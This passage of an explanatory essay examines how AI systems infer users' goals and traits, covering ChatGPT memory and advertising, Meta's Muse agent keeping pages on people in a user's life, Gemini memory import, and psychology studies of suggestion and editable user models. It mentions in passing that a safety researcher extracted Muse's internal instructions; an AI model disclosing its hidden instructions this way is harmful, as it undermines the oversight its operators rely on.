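Fifteen other accurate inferences were uncomfortable because they revealed matters such as emotional struggles or unpublished research. One participant felt that an inference about legal records and gender identity was "a little bit of a violation", particularly in the current political climate. A better model would not help with such cases and might produce more of them.

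Monteiro and colleagues' statistical model gives a similar result. It estimates how each rating relates to comfort with the platform using an inference, while holding the other ratings constant. People were more comfortable with inferences they found useful and less comfortable with intrusive ones, but accuracy had no clear separate effect. Accurate inferences also tended to be rated as useful, so the two effects are hard to separate with so few participants. Still, the result suggests that people tolerate an inference mainly because it helps them, rather than because it is accurate.

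On goals specifically, the researchers report only that reactions varied, with no consistent pattern across the group. One participant wanted personal life kept private from everyone, but welcomed personalisation based on professional interests and long-term goals. This distinction could explain some of the variation, since people are unlikely to want the same rule for the goals "wants to become a manager" and "wants to leave a partner".

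### Correction and restriction

Participants wanted two remedies, correction and restriction. Correction means changing or withdrawing a wrong inference. The participant whose single request had been interpreted as a standing habit wanted to be able to reply that the inference was wrong. Restriction means keeping an inference but limiting who can use it, or for what, which suits inferences that are accurate but private.

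Using the wrong remedy can make things worse. If a program wrongly infers that someone is moving to save money, hiding this from advertisers would still leave its plans based on a false goal. If the person does feel out of place in their community, they could "correct" that inference only by lying. Correction can also reduce privacy, because replacing "wants a cheaper city" with the right goal might require the person to reveal something more sensitive than the mistake. They would need a way to reject an inference without explaining why.

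ChatGPT's controls provide both remedies only in part. Users can correct an inference only if it appears in the summary. "Don't mention this again" is closer to restriction, but it reduces references to the information and doesn't let users allow one use and forbid another, such as having ChatGPT consider their health when suggesting recipes but not when helping with a job application.

Some participants also wanted inferences to expire. An inference that is useful while someone is writing a cover letter may have no value a month later. Monteiro and colleagues propose that users should be able to accept or reject an inference when the system makes it. Under their proposal, users could also correct it, restrict it or set an end date for it while the system keeps it, and approve each new recipient. A few hundred messages yielded about 400 inferences, too many for anyone to review them all.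 The researchers recognise that constant requests for permission would burden users, and leave future designers to decide how to balance individual decisions with standing preferences.

Dash and colleagues prefer to prevent unwanted memories from forming. They trained models to predict what ChatGPT would remember from a message and to suggest wording that reveals less about the user. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" In a test with 36 messages, GPT-4o rated nearly all the new versions less personal, and the researchers found that most still produced useful answers.

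But they did not test whether ChatGPT would still save a memory. It had inferred that one user liked Nirvana from a request that never mentioned the user's taste, so it might well infer from the reworded question that the user smokes cannabis. For this reason, Monteiro and colleagues argue that limiting what people disclose cannot fully control what a system infers.

### When advertisers or other tools use an inference

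Participants were much less comfortable with inferences being used beyond the chatbot. They rated from 1 to 5 how comfortable they were with the platform using each inference to improve future conversations, advertisers using it to show relevant ads, and other tools using it to act on the participant's behalf.

| Type of inference | Platform | Advertisers | Other tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.75 | 2.58 | 2.34 |
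| Interests | 4.17 | 2.89 | 2.61 |
| Relationships | 3.11 | 2.09 | 2.03 |

Even the nine participants most concerned about privacy gave the platform an average of 3.56. People had chosen to use ChatGPT and felt they were getting something in return, which was not the case with advertisers. Several worried that companies could exploit a weakness, such as a health problem or trouble managing time. With other tools, some wanted to approve each action first. Each question paired a recipient with a particular use, so we can't tell from the ratings whether people objected to the recipient or the use.

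OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, advertisements may appear to adults on the free plan and on Go, its cheaper paid plan. The system that selects them uses the "context and intent" of the current conversation, which involves inferring what the user is trying to do. If the user has personalised advertisements turned on, the system can also use past chats and ChatGPT's memory of them to choose which advertisements to show.

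OpenAI chooses which advertisements to show and gives advertisers only combined figures, such as total views and clicks, not the memories. It also keeps advertisements away from conversations about health, mental health and politics. This arrangement falls between two of the uses in Monteiro and colleagues' study, since the platform holds the inference but uses it for advertising. The rating of 2.58 may therefore overstate people's discomfort with it. Someone who expects ChatGPT to use their plans to give better answers might still object if those plans led to advertisements for removal firms.

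Users can turn off personalised advertisements, or stop past chats and memory from influencing advertisements while leaving memory on for ordinary answers. Some participants wanted to restrict information by purpose in this way, but the setting applies to the whole memory, not to single inferences. For example, a user can't allow advertisements based on an interest in photography but block those based on a planned move. With personalisation off, the current conversation still influences which advertisements the user sees. OpenAI did not initially offer personalised advertisements in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

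Meta also uses chats for advertising. In October 2025 it announced that from 16 December its advertising system would use conversations with Meta AI, its chatbot on Facebook, Instagram and other services (Roytburg, 2025, *Meta just tied your private AI chats to its ad business*, Fortune).

### Muse and the people in a user's life

That policy came before Muse, the personal assistant that Meta launched on 8 September 2026, and does not establish that Meta uses Muse's records for advertising. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals". It can fill in forms, negotiate a bill or adjust a training plan, and keeps working after the user closes the app.

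To help its users, Muse also keeps records of the people in their lives. In October, WIRED reported on internal instructions that Karan Joshi, an AI safety researcher, had extracted from the assistant. According to Tech Times UK's summary of that report, *Meta's Muse AI Has a 'Page' for Everyone in Your Life* (2026), the instructions call for a page on every person in the user's life, including relatives, friends, colleagues and people the user follows. Muse updates these pages hourly and keeps them as internal records, not public profiles.

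Each page has headings for facts, history, the relationship, things in common, open threads and ways to strengthen the relationship. An open thread could be a move to a new apartment or a shared savings goal. Under the relationship heading, Muse is meant to record how close the two people are, what their relationship is built on and what it seems to need. It can then suggest a conversation topic or a way to offer support.

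The instructions tell Muse to rely on evidence and to leave a page blank rather than invent details. This should reduce fabrication, but it would not prevent Muse from misreading real messages. For example, if two friends message each other less after one starts planning a move, Muse could infer that the friendship needs attention, although they may be talking in person instead. The extracted instructions show what Meta wants Muse to record, but they don't measure how often it gets relationships right.

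Relationships were also the category that Monteiro and colleagues' participants least wanted to share. Those inferences were about the participants themselves, whereas Muse's pages include people who do not use it. Booth (2026) reported this for TIME in *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* after reviewing the instructions, and also found that Muse shares anonymised insights across its system.

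The user can wipe Muse's memories or disconnect a service, but a friend who has never used it may not know there is a page to correct. The user also can't reliably make corrections for the friend. They can spot a wrong birthday, but if Muse misjudges why the friend wants to move, the user may be making the same mistake.

Meta has put more safeguards around what Muse does. Meta says Muse asks for approval before sending an email or making a purchase. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes a separate system, Sentinel, which controls Muse's access to the internet and connected services and can allow an action, block it or refer it to the user. A mistaken note about a friendship would not trigger this check until Muse tried to act on it, and the user would then be approving only a message to the friend, not the inference behind it.

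Axios also reports that each user's workspace is private to them but runs on Meta's infrastructure, and that Meta can use queries to its models unless the user opts out. Meta was planning a confidential version, in which it could not see inside the workspace, before the end of the year.

### Taking memories to another company

In March 2026 Google introduced a way to import memories from other assistants into Gemini, so a user's memories can reach a company that never saw the original conversations. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) describes Google's demonstration. The user copies a prompt from Gemini into their old assistant, pastes the result into Gemini and clicks a button to add it. In the demonstration, the pasted text is titled "User Onboarding Memory Log" and includes a description of itself as "a durable synthesis" of the person's stored memories.

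This saves people from explaining themselves again and makes it easier to leave a company they no longer want to use. Users also paste the text themselves, so they can correct it before Gemini receives it. That may be their best chance to read what an assistant has concluded about them. But because the tool is presented as a way to save time, people are more likely to paste the text without reading it closely.

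Gaertner objects that such a log records more of what a system inferred people meant than of what they said. Moving the log to another system makes the two harder to tell apart. In ChatGPT, the person who asked for bands like Nirvana could look for the original request and see how little evidence there was for "User likes Nirvana." If they paste only the summary into Gemini, Gemini could reasonably treat that claim as something they had said about themselves.

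A mistaken music preference would do little harm, but a mistaken goal such as "wants to move to a cheaper city" could affect advice about jobs, schools and savings. If the user later realised the goal was wrong and corrected it in ChatGPT, Gemini's copy would stay wrong until they corrected it there too.

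## Experiments in which a machine's account changes what people believe about themselves

A user who reads a memory log and leaves a goal in it has in effect agreed with that goal. Most of the accuracy figures for these systems rest on this kind of agreement. In the studies of the General User Model, ChatGPT histories and Tempo, participants accepted between 76% and 80% of the statements, although some Tempo users approved flattering ones without checking the evidence. These percentages are evidence of accuracy only if people would have rejected wrong statements. Since the 1940s, psychologists have been testing whether people reject wrong statements about themselves, usually by deceiving the participants.

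### One profile for 39 students

*The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (Forer, 1949) describes an experiment on Forer's introductory psychology class. The 39 students filled in a personality test he had devised, which covered hobbies, reading and secret hopes. A week later he gave each of them a typed sketch with their name on it. Every sketch contained the same 13 statements, most of them from a newsstand astrology book. Forer kept the students two seats apart so that nobody would find out the sketches were identical.

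On a scale from 0 to 5, the students gave the sketch an average of 4.26 for revealing their basic characteristics. They marked an average of 10.2 of the 13 statements as true, or about 78%. This matches the level of acceptance that the Stanford systems and the ChatGPT study achieved, even though the sketch wasn't based on anything the students had written.

The comparison is a little unfair to the software, because Forer chose statements that would fit almost anyone. For example, 38 of the 39 readers accepted that they sometimes doubt whether they have made the right decision. A statement such as "Is working through comments from their advisor" would fit far fewer people.

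Two of Forer's statements were about goals, and fewer students accepted them than most of the others. Of the 39 students, 28 accepted "Security is one of your major goals in life", and only 12 accepted that some of their aspirations were pretty unrealistic. People evidently do reject some statements, especially unflattering ones. Still, a large share accepted the life goal of security, which Forer had assigned to everybody.

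The most sceptical student accepted five statements and rated the sketch 2, but rated the test itself 4. Across the class, Forer found no significant relationship between how many statements students accepted and how highly they rated the test. He concluded that a minimum of agreement is enough for people to accept the whole test. Someone who recognises two or three of their strivings in Tempo may likewise trust the rest.

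Later classes rated their profiles much as Forer's did. Dickson and Kelly (1985) reviewed the later research in *The Barnum Effect in Personality Assessment*, and lecture slides from the University of Western Ontario give an average rating of 4.2 for replications from the 1970s and 1980s. But Forer gave nobody a genuine profile, so his experiment can't show how much higher an accurate one would have scored.

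### Defending a choice one did not make

Forer's students accepted vague statements. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues tested whether people would also accept a specific falsehood about a choice they had made a few seconds earlier. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed the participant the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 rounds, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

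Participants objected at the time to 46 of 354 swaps, or 13%. Counting what they said in interviews afterwards, they detected at most 26%, and they did no better when the two faces looked very different. Their reasons for "choosing" the wrong face were as detailed, emotional and confident as their reasons for faces they had chosen. Some praised the smile of a woman who was not smiling. Others mentioned a feature that only the wrong face had, which cannot have been why they made the original choice.

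The researchers called this choice blindness. Hall and colleagues found something similar with jam and tea in *Magic at the Marketplace* (2010). People caught no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the experimenters replaced cinnamon-apple jam with bitter grapefruit.

If people can explain a preference for a face they turned down, they might explain an inferred goal just as fluently. If the program told the person with the spreadsheet that they were moving for the sake of the family, they would easily find reasons why it was true, and those reasons would sound the same whether or not the program was right.

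Grassi and colleagues argue in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) that many participants in such experiments notice the swap and keep quiet. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between photographs on a screen, and the computer showed them the wrong picture in 8 of 30 rounds. They reported 56% of the swaps at once. Afterwards the researchers explained the deception, showed them all the pairs and asked which ones the computer had swapped. Participants picked out 84% of the swaps and made few false accusations. Only 7% of swaps went unreported both during and after the experiment.

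Pupil measurements supported this. Pupils widen with surprise, and participants' pupils widened after swaps they let pass without comment. Of the ten people who never objected during the experiment, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of it, and eight admitted making up reasons for pictures they had not picked.

Johansson had anticipated this criticism. He told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that interviews with his participants had ruled out a reluctance to speak up. Swaps would also have been easier to notice in the newer experiment, which had more of them and showed each wrong picture for five seconds before asking for an explanation. What people say once they know about a trick may also be unreliable. Three weeks after Forer revealed his trick, eight of 32 students remembered giving the sketch a lower rating than they had, and none remembered giving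 a higher one. But wounded pride would not help anyone pick out the right pairs from memory, so some of the original effect was probably politeness.

A participant who doesn't notice that an inferred goal is wrong will tick "agree", and so will one who notices but doesn't want to make a fuss. Both distort the rating equally, but the participant who missed the error may start to hold the goal, while the polite one's beliefs don't change. Grassi and colleagues cite earlier studies in which false feedback about people's choices later changed their preferences and political attitudes, though they doubt how general such findings are.

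### Meters that tell people how they feel

People may accept an account of themselves more readily from a machine than from an experimenter with a pack of cards. In *Dice in the Black Box*, Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2017) asked 12 people to write about three recent events that had affected them emotionally. A gauge above the text moved as they typed, and they read on the page that an algorithm was assessing how positive or negative their writing was. In fact, the gauge moved at random whenever they typed a word of more than four letters, with a slight bias that made it drift up or down.

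The median rating was 5 out of 7, which meant "slightly accurate". Several people had tested the gauge. One typed "father" and "trust", saw it rise both times, and inferred that it associated family and trust with good feelings. Another said it made mistakes because they had not given it enough to work with. Three wrote as though it could see past their words to how they really felt.

This pilot study had no working gauge for comparison, and four of the 12 participants knew the researchers and had helped to fix early versions. A needle that drifts in one direction will also match the mood of some people's writing by chance, so not every favourable rating was a mistake. The pilot does show that users can still find random output convincing after trying to check it.

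Hollis and colleagues (2018), in *On Being Told How We Feel*, ran a better-controlled experiment with 64 people. A sensor measured the electrical conductance of their skin, which rises with both excitement and anxiety. The researchers varied only how the system labelled the readings. One group saw high readings labelled "alert and engaged", another saw them labelled "stressed", and a third saw the readings without labels. The labels significantly changed the emotions people reported feeling. Some participants set aside their own judgement because they believed the sensor could detect something about them that they could not.

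Skin conductance, like an evening of school searches, is ambiguous. The same reading fits both "stressed" and "alert and engaged", so people take the interpretation from the machine and then appear to confirm it. If a researcher had asked the group given each label whether the system was accurate, many people in both groups would have said yes.

Showing people how a system works does not reliably fix this. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, studied a mood meter that did analyse what people wrote. An explanation helped users who had no idea how the meter worked, but those who already had a theory lost confidence in it because they fixated on its flaws. Users' trust depended partly on their prior beliefs, so it was a poor guide to how good the meter was.

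Springer and colleagues describe earlier research on KnowMe, a program that inferred personality from social media posts. Its users hesitated to correct its descriptions even when they disagreed with them, some because they thought the program was more credible than they were.

### Advertisements as labels

People can also adopt a machine's view of them when that view is only implied. Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016), in *An Audience of One*, studied advertisements that people believed a company had chosen for them based on their online behaviour. Such an advertisement suggests that the company has inferred what sort of person they are, and participants adjusted their view of themselves to match. For example, when the product was environmentally friendly, they came to see themselves as greener than people who saw the same advertisement without believing that it reflected their behaviour.

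The new self-image also made them more interested in the product and more willing to support an environmental cause that the advertisement had not mentioned. The effect appeared only when the label was plausibly connected to their past behaviour, so people were not accepting arbitrary descriptions. But software infers goals from behaviour, so the goals it infers nearly always have a plausible connection to it.

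If a program tells someone that they are trying to build a stable home and they then visit three schools, the visits may confirm the inference or result from it. This makes later behaviour hard to interpret. The same problem arose when Lumière's volunteers were given mistaken advice and tried the features it described.

### Twenty people and a model's portrait of their values

*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) comes closer to testing goals. The study used Shalom Schwartz's questionnaire, which measures 19 values, including achievement, tradition and personal security, with 57 questions. Schwartz defines values as goals that apply across situations and serve as guiding principles, so they are closely related to strivings.

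Twenty people in their twenties chatted with Day, a companion chatbot built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, for an average of 24 days. They each sent it about 159 messages, on topics from rodeos to exam stress, and were not asked about their values in the chats. They also filled in the questionnaire. A language model then read each person's chats and predicted their answers to the same 57 questions. The researchers named their set of tests and interviews the Value-Alignment Perception Toolkit.

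In the main comparison, participants saw two charts of their values, one based on their own answers and one on the model's, without knowing which was which. Fifteen thought their own chart represented them better, and five chose the model's. With so few people, the true share who would prefer the model's chart could be anywhere from about 9% to 49%.

The five participants had not yet read the model's reasons for its answers, so those reasons can't have swayed them. But some had not filled in the questionnaire very well. One realised later that she had misread several questions. Another, who is Korean, said that Koreans tend to choose the middle of a scale and that she would be more opinionated if she did it again. Their preference for the model's chart is therefore weak evidence that its picture of them was more accurate than their own, because the model may only have completed the questionnaire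 more carefully.

Yun and colleagues also included the kind of false portrait that the Stanford studies lacked. The model answered five questions on each participant's behalf, including one about what responsibility the wealthy have to society and three that the participant had written. It produced four versions of each answer, one based on the participant's chats, one on their questionnaire scores, one on a random set of values and one on the opposite of their own outlook. Participants rated how much each version was like them on a scale from 1 to 6, again without knowing what each was based on.

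| Basis of the answer | Wealth | Community or individual freedom | Participant's own questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| Questionnaire scores | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Random values | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| Opposite outlook | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

Participants could clearly tell the difference, which is better evidence of insight than any acceptance rate. But they rated the random answers less harshly, close to the middle of the scale, and some said these were general enough to suit anyone. One participant gave top marks to both the answer based on his chats and its opposite, and saw no contradiction. The ratings also don't separate what an answer says from how it sounds, and the answers based on chats imitated participants' writing style, down to the filler words at the start of their sentences.

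The model's answers to the questionnaire were within one point of the person's own 64% of the time, but two rolls of a die land within one point of each other 44% of the time. The model's accuracy also looks higher on questions that most people answer the same way. On the value of developing one's own ideas, it came within a point 75% of the time, but its agreement with participants after correction for chance was 0.01, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probably nearly everyone rated this value highly, so any high guess would have been close, which is a numerical form of the Barnum effect. Corrected agreement was highest for humility, at 0.48, and was 0.31 for personal security, the goal that Forer had assigned to his whole class.

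### Changing one's answer after reading the model's

After choosing between the charts, participants could read the model's reasoning for every answer. One man had rated the importance of a secure and stable country 5 out of 6. The model had answered 2 for him because the subject had never come up in casual conversation. After reading this, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." He may have been right, but the model had no evidence about his view. It had treated his not mentioning the subject as indifference, and its explanation was plausible enough to make him doubt his own answer.

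Yun, Taranova and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* that several participants noticed themselves giving way like this as it happened. Others kept their own view. One man found it forced when the model used his enjoyment of a cheap kebab as part of its evidence that he cared little about wealth. The model gave a woman who said she was "embarrassed to exist" the top score for wanting to avoid being shamed, although she had rated herself 3 and insisted that she didn't much mind what other people thought.

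Occasionally the disagreement was useful. One participant had given 5 to caring for nature, and the model had given 2. On reflection, she said that she cared a lot but was doing little about it. Both scores could be defended, because they reflected a real difference between what she valued and what she was pursuing. Comparing them helped her understand herself a little better.

Thirteen of the 20 participants left convinced that AI can understand human values. Their conviction is weak evidence that it can, since Forer's students were just as impressed by his personality test, which gave all of them the same description.

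Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Self*, asked 28 people, nearly all of them graduate students, to write about something stressful. OpenAI's GPT-4o then rewrote each story in a more constructive light, as a therapist might help someone see a failure as a setback. Most participants felt less negative afterwards, but they also felt that the new version was less authentic, less their own, and closer to the person they aspired to be than to the person they were.

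So people do not simply accept whatever a model writes about them, at least when they can see what it has changed. The result also suggests another reason to distrust a favourable reaction. Someone may welcome an inferred goal because it makes them feel better, and the goal may be something they only aspire to, even though the program presents it as something they are already doing.

### Why computers do well on personality

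None of these effects can explain a well-known result from Facebook. *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) predicted people's scores on a personality questionnaire from the pages they had Liked. The predictions correlated with people's self-ratings at 0.56, compared with 0.49 for their Facebook friends' judgements. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

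Participants described themselves without seeing the computer's judgement, so suggestion played no part. Vague statements could not have helped the program either, because a correlation depends on telling people apart, for instance by giving higher sociability scores to people who rate themselves as more sociable. A program that called everyone sociable at times and reserved at others would have shown no correlation with the self-ratings.

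The computer had one advantage over the friends: it had learned from other people's Likes and self-ratings to reproduce how people describe themselves, whereas a friend was giving an outside opinion. On traits such as intelligence, where Vazire found friends to be better judges, a friend who disagrees with someone's self-rating may be right. The result is still strong evidence that traces of behaviour contain information about personality.

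Goals are harder to infer than traits for several reasons. A trait is a general tendency in how someone behaves, so a record of behaviour is direct evidence of it. Someone who Likes dozens of pages about parties is probably sociable, whatever their reasons. But the two possible goals behind the school searches could belong to people with identical scores on every trait.

Personality researchers also have a fixed list of traits and can score everyone on each, so a program can learn from thousands of people who have answered the same questions. Nobody has a comparable list of life goals. "Giving the family a settled home" and "getting out of this town" can't be scored on a single scale, and a program's training data from other people may not include the goal that matters to a particular person. Schwartz's values partly solve this problem, since everyone can rate the same 19. But someone who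 values security might look for it either by moving or by staying where they are.

Traits change slowly, so a questionnaire from last year is still a fair test of a prediction about them made today. It may not be a fair test of a prediction about goals, because a goal can disappear when someone gets a job offer.

### Separating insight from suggestion

A first step would be to test whether people can recognise their own profile. Skepticality reproduces a test that the psychologist Barry Beyerstein proposed for graphologists and astrologers. The practitioner writes profiles for a group of clients, someone removes the names, and each client reads all of them and picks the one that fits best. With ten equally plausible profiles, people would pick their own 10% of the time by chance. Statements that fit everybody would not raise that rate, and neither would a client's wish to be agreeable.

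In an experiment on goals, researchers would have to remove names and other identifying details, and match people in similar circumstances. Someone planning a move, for example, would see goals inferred for other people who are moving.

Recognising a goal as one's own is still self-reported, so a full experiment should also measure later behaviour. Participants would first write down their goals. The software would then infer goals from their records, and researchers would add false ones, written in the same style but taken from a similar person. Participants would rate some of these goals without knowing which were false. The researchers would withhold the rest, chosen at random, from both the participant and any assistant, so that neither could act on them.

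For every goal, true or false, the researchers would decide in advance what the person should do over the following months if they held it. They would have to choose behaviour that separates the goal from its rivals. Visiting schools would not do for the person planning a move, but turning down homes near their friends might. People who did not know where each goal had come from would then check whether the behaviour occurred. Suppose the results were as follows:

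| Source of the goal | Participant saw it | Researchers kept it sealed |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's own record | 55% | 40% |
| A similar person's record | 35% | 20% |

The predicted behaviour followed 40% of the sealed goals drawn from the person's own record and 20% of those drawn from someone else's. This gap of 20 percentage points is insight, because participants had not been told the goals. Seeing a goal raised the figure by 15 points whichever record it came from, which is suggestion, and brought the figure for people's own records to 55%. Researchers who showed people every inference and included no false ones would have found only that 55%, and might have credited all of it to the software.

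The numbers are invented, but they give an idea of how large a study would need to be. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 40% and 55%, researchers would need about 170 goals in each group, and more if several came from the same person. Tempo produced about 69 strivings for its 14 participants.

The false goals also raise an ethical problem because, if suggestion works, some participants will spend months acting on a stranger's goal. This does little harm if the goal is "trying to read more widely", but it would be indefensible to tell someone falsely that they want to leave their partner, and telling them the truth at the end might not undo the effect. Researchers could test such goals only by keeping the software's inferences sealed from participants, which would show whether the inferences were right but not how hearing them affects people.

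## Profiles that users can edit, and whether editing works

Developers of teaching software were among the first to let people read and dispute a program's conclusions about them. Such software keeps a user model of what each student knows and uses it to choose exercises and explanations. Bull and Pain (1995), in *Did I Say What I Think I Said, and Do You Agree*, described Mr Collins, a program that taught pronoun placement in European Portuguese and let students see and challenge its model of them.

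### Mr Collins and the disputed grammar rule

Even a grammar mistake can have several causes. Bull (1997), in *Collaborative Student Modelling in Foreign Language Learning*, describes four students who put a pronoun after a conditional verb when it belonged inside the verb. One believed that this was the rule. Two others didn't, but they hadn't noticed that the verb was conditional. The fourth wasn't sure what the rule was. A program given only the misplaced pronoun would have treated all four alike, so Bull designed the program Mr Collins to ask the student.

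After each answer, the student chooses one of four levels of confidence, from "very sure" to "very unsure". The program sets its own confidence on the same scale, based on the student's last five attempts at the rule. If the two are more than one level apart, the program starts a negotiation, which the student conducts through menus.

Students can set their own confidence to any level they like, though the program may point out that their recent answers don't support it. To change the program's level, they have to give it evidence. They can take a test sentence, and if they get it right, the program raises its confidence. They can also ask to see the evidence against them, or accept a level halfway between their level and the program's if the gap is small enough. If the student still disagrees, the program keeps its own level and stores the student's alongside it.

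Bull and Pain chose this design because they expected negotiation to make the model more accurate and thought students would learn by having to examine what they knew. Storing both views is also useful because a student who keeps getting a rule right but doubts their answers needs different help from one who is confidently wrong.

Nine adult beginners tried Mr Collins for between 30 minutes and two hours. All nine looked at the program's model of them, six after a prompt, and five tried to change something in it. All nine wanted to be able to change the model, and seven wanted the program to challenge changes that conflicted with its own assessment. The study shows that people will use such controls, but it doesn't show that the controls work, because Bull did not measure whether negotiation made the model more accurate and assumed that inspecting it led to some reflection.

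Later research provides stronger evidence for the benefit to learning than for the benefit to accuracy. *Negotiated learner modelling to maintain today's learner models* (Bull, 2016) reports a study of 25 children aged 10 and 11 who used a program called CALMsystem. Some could only look at their model, while others could also discuss it with a chatbot. Both groups became better at judging their own knowledge, and the chatbot group improved more.

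Britland (2010) tested whether people could find mistakes planted in software's models of them. Most participants corrected misconceptions that the software had wrongly attributed to them, but none fixed the false statements about what they knew. Being able to edit a model therefore doesn't guarantee that people will correct its mistakes.

Bull's review describes other teaching programs that settle disagreements differently. xOLM accepts the student's challenge if discussion fails, EER-Tutor keeps control and asks the student more questions, and EI-OSM leaves the decision to a teacher. All of them can draw on the student's answers to exercises, but no similar test could prove that the person planning a move wants a settled home and not a cheaper city. A program could still copy Mr Collins by storing both "wants a cheaper city (inferred)" and "wants a settled home (stated)", though it would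 then have to decide which one to act on.

### Models that people can question

Judy Kay, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, calls a user model scrutable if its owner can see what it contains and how the system reached its conclusions. In *Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces* (2001), she gives the example of an imaginary reader called Jane, whose electronic newspaper recommends a film about Flipper the dolphin. Jane should be able to find out that the system inferred she likes such films because she rated several highly and ordered others online. If she had ordered those for a niece, she would see where the inference went wrong.

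To make this possible, Kay's group stored each belief with its sources. Kay's *Learner Control* (2001) adds that people need an overview of a large model, a way to examine the details, and explanations of unfamiliar terms. A child can't correct a claim about "minuends" without knowing that a minuend is the number from which another is subtracted. Kay also wanted people to be able to try a change to the model, see how the software would then treat them, and undo the change.

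The Sydney group found this hard to achieve even with a very simple model. *How to give the user a sense of control over the personalization* describes Tutor3, which adapted lessons to students' answers to eight questions about themselves and inferred nothing. A link at the bottom of each adapted page led to an explanation of what the program had included or left out. Three of the five people who tested it needed help to find the link, and one of those three also couldn't find the page for changing their answers. Most understood the explanations once they reached them.

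### When editing made the news worse

Ahn, Brusilovsky and colleagues (2007), in *Open User Profiles for Adaptive News Systems*, measured what happened when people edited their profiles. Their website, YourNews, built a profile from the 100 most heavily weighted words in the articles someone had read on a subject, and ranked new articles by how closely their words matched it. Users could see these keywords, with the more important ones in larger type. They could click a keyword to remove it or type in a new one, and the recommended articles changed immediately.

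Ten graduate students acted as analysts preparing reports on two subjects, school security and food contamination. Each student used the editable profile for one subject and a version with a hidden profile for the other. They worked on each subject for 15 minutes in each of two sessions. Three annotators rated the relevance of the 456 articles the students had seen.

In the second session, the version with the hidden profile performed better. More than 90% of the articles at the top of its lists were relevant, a significantly higher share than in the editable version. The students' own reports were also worse when they could edit:

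| | Hidden profile | Editable profile |
|---|---|---|
| Share of chosen articles that were relevant | 87% | 75% |
| Share of main school security events covered | 78% | 71% |
| Share of main food contamination events covered | 75% | 60% |

Students who edited more tended to get worse recommendations. After one student removed 15 keywords and added one, only 30% of the top 20 articles were relevant. Two students with the same subject made no edits, and at least 94% of their top articles were relevant. Removing keywords seemed to do more harm than adding them. But only five students used the editable version for each subject, and some may have edited more because their recommendations were already poor. That could explain the differences between individual students, though not why the editable version did worse overall.

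Ahn and colleagues had expected the opposite. In an earlier experiment by Annika Waern, editing had improved bad profiles but usually harmed good ones, and the participants had to wait to see the results. Ahn's group thought people would learn from their mistakes if the list changed at once. The group concluded that the students probably couldn't tell good recommendations from bad ones. The students trusted both versions about equally and rated the editable one slightly higher overall, though the difference was not significant.

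They offer a second explanation. YourNews kept recommending articles that repeated what the students already knew, and some students may have removed keywords to get rid of those articles. The annotators would still have counted a repetitive article as relevant, so the lists could have scored worse while becoming more useful. This can't be the whole explanation, because the students with editable profiles also covered fewer of the main events in their reports.

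### Editing towards a different self

The students in this experiment were assigned their subjects, so there was a fairly clear standard for a good article, but people who edit their own profiles may be trying to change what they read. The person planning a move might remove "luxury homes" because they spend too many evenings looking at houses they will never buy, then still click on the next luxury listing that appears.

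Suppose a person usually clicks on six of every ten recommendations and is later glad they read two of them. After editing their profile, they click on four and are glad they read three. A system that measures success by clicks would record a one-third drop, although the person got more of what they wanted. Its designers might conclude, as Ahn's group did, that editing harms recommendations, but in this case they would be wrong because clicks don't measure whether people are glad they read something.

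A system that learns from its prediction errors might reverse a user's edit. Wu's software, which builds profiles from people's online posts, compares its predictions with what each person does. When a prediction is wrong enough, a language model finds the part of the profile that caused the error and revises it. If someone changed such a profile to describe the person they hoped to become, every lapse into an old habit would count as evidence against the edit. Wu limits how much the profile can change at once, which would slow the reversal but not stop it.

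People can also be wrong about what they will value. Someone might add "classical music" to a profile and find after a month that they don't enjoy it. The system could keep the aspiration separate from its prediction, as Mr Collins does with the two levels of confidence, and later ask whether the person was glad of the recommendations. The answer would test the edit against the person's considered view, without assuming that every click shows what they value.

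### Feedback buttons and lists of interests

Most people have had much cruder controls than these. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, tested YouTube's controls in *Does This Button Work?* (2022), using data from 22,722 volunteers who had installed its browser extension. The extension added a button to videos that let volunteers reject a recommendation. Depending on the volunteer's group, pressing it sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback, or none. Mozilla then measured how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected ones.

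| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented, compared with no feedback |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

Even the most effective control left more than half of the unwanted recommendations in place. YouTube replied that its controls were not meant to block whole topics or viewpoints. The buttons are ambiguous, because someone who clicks "Not interested" on a video about mortgages might be rejecting that video, its presenter or the whole subject.

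Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) found the same button much more effective in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*. They programmed automated accounts to watch many videos on one topic and then try to remove it from their recommendations. Repeatedly clicking "Not interested" removed an average of 88% of the topic's recommendations from the home page. But these accounts simulated a single interest and kept clicking, whereas Mozilla's volunteers used YouTube as usual. The button can evidently work for someone persistent enough, but 44% of the 300 American users in the paper's survey didn't know it existed.

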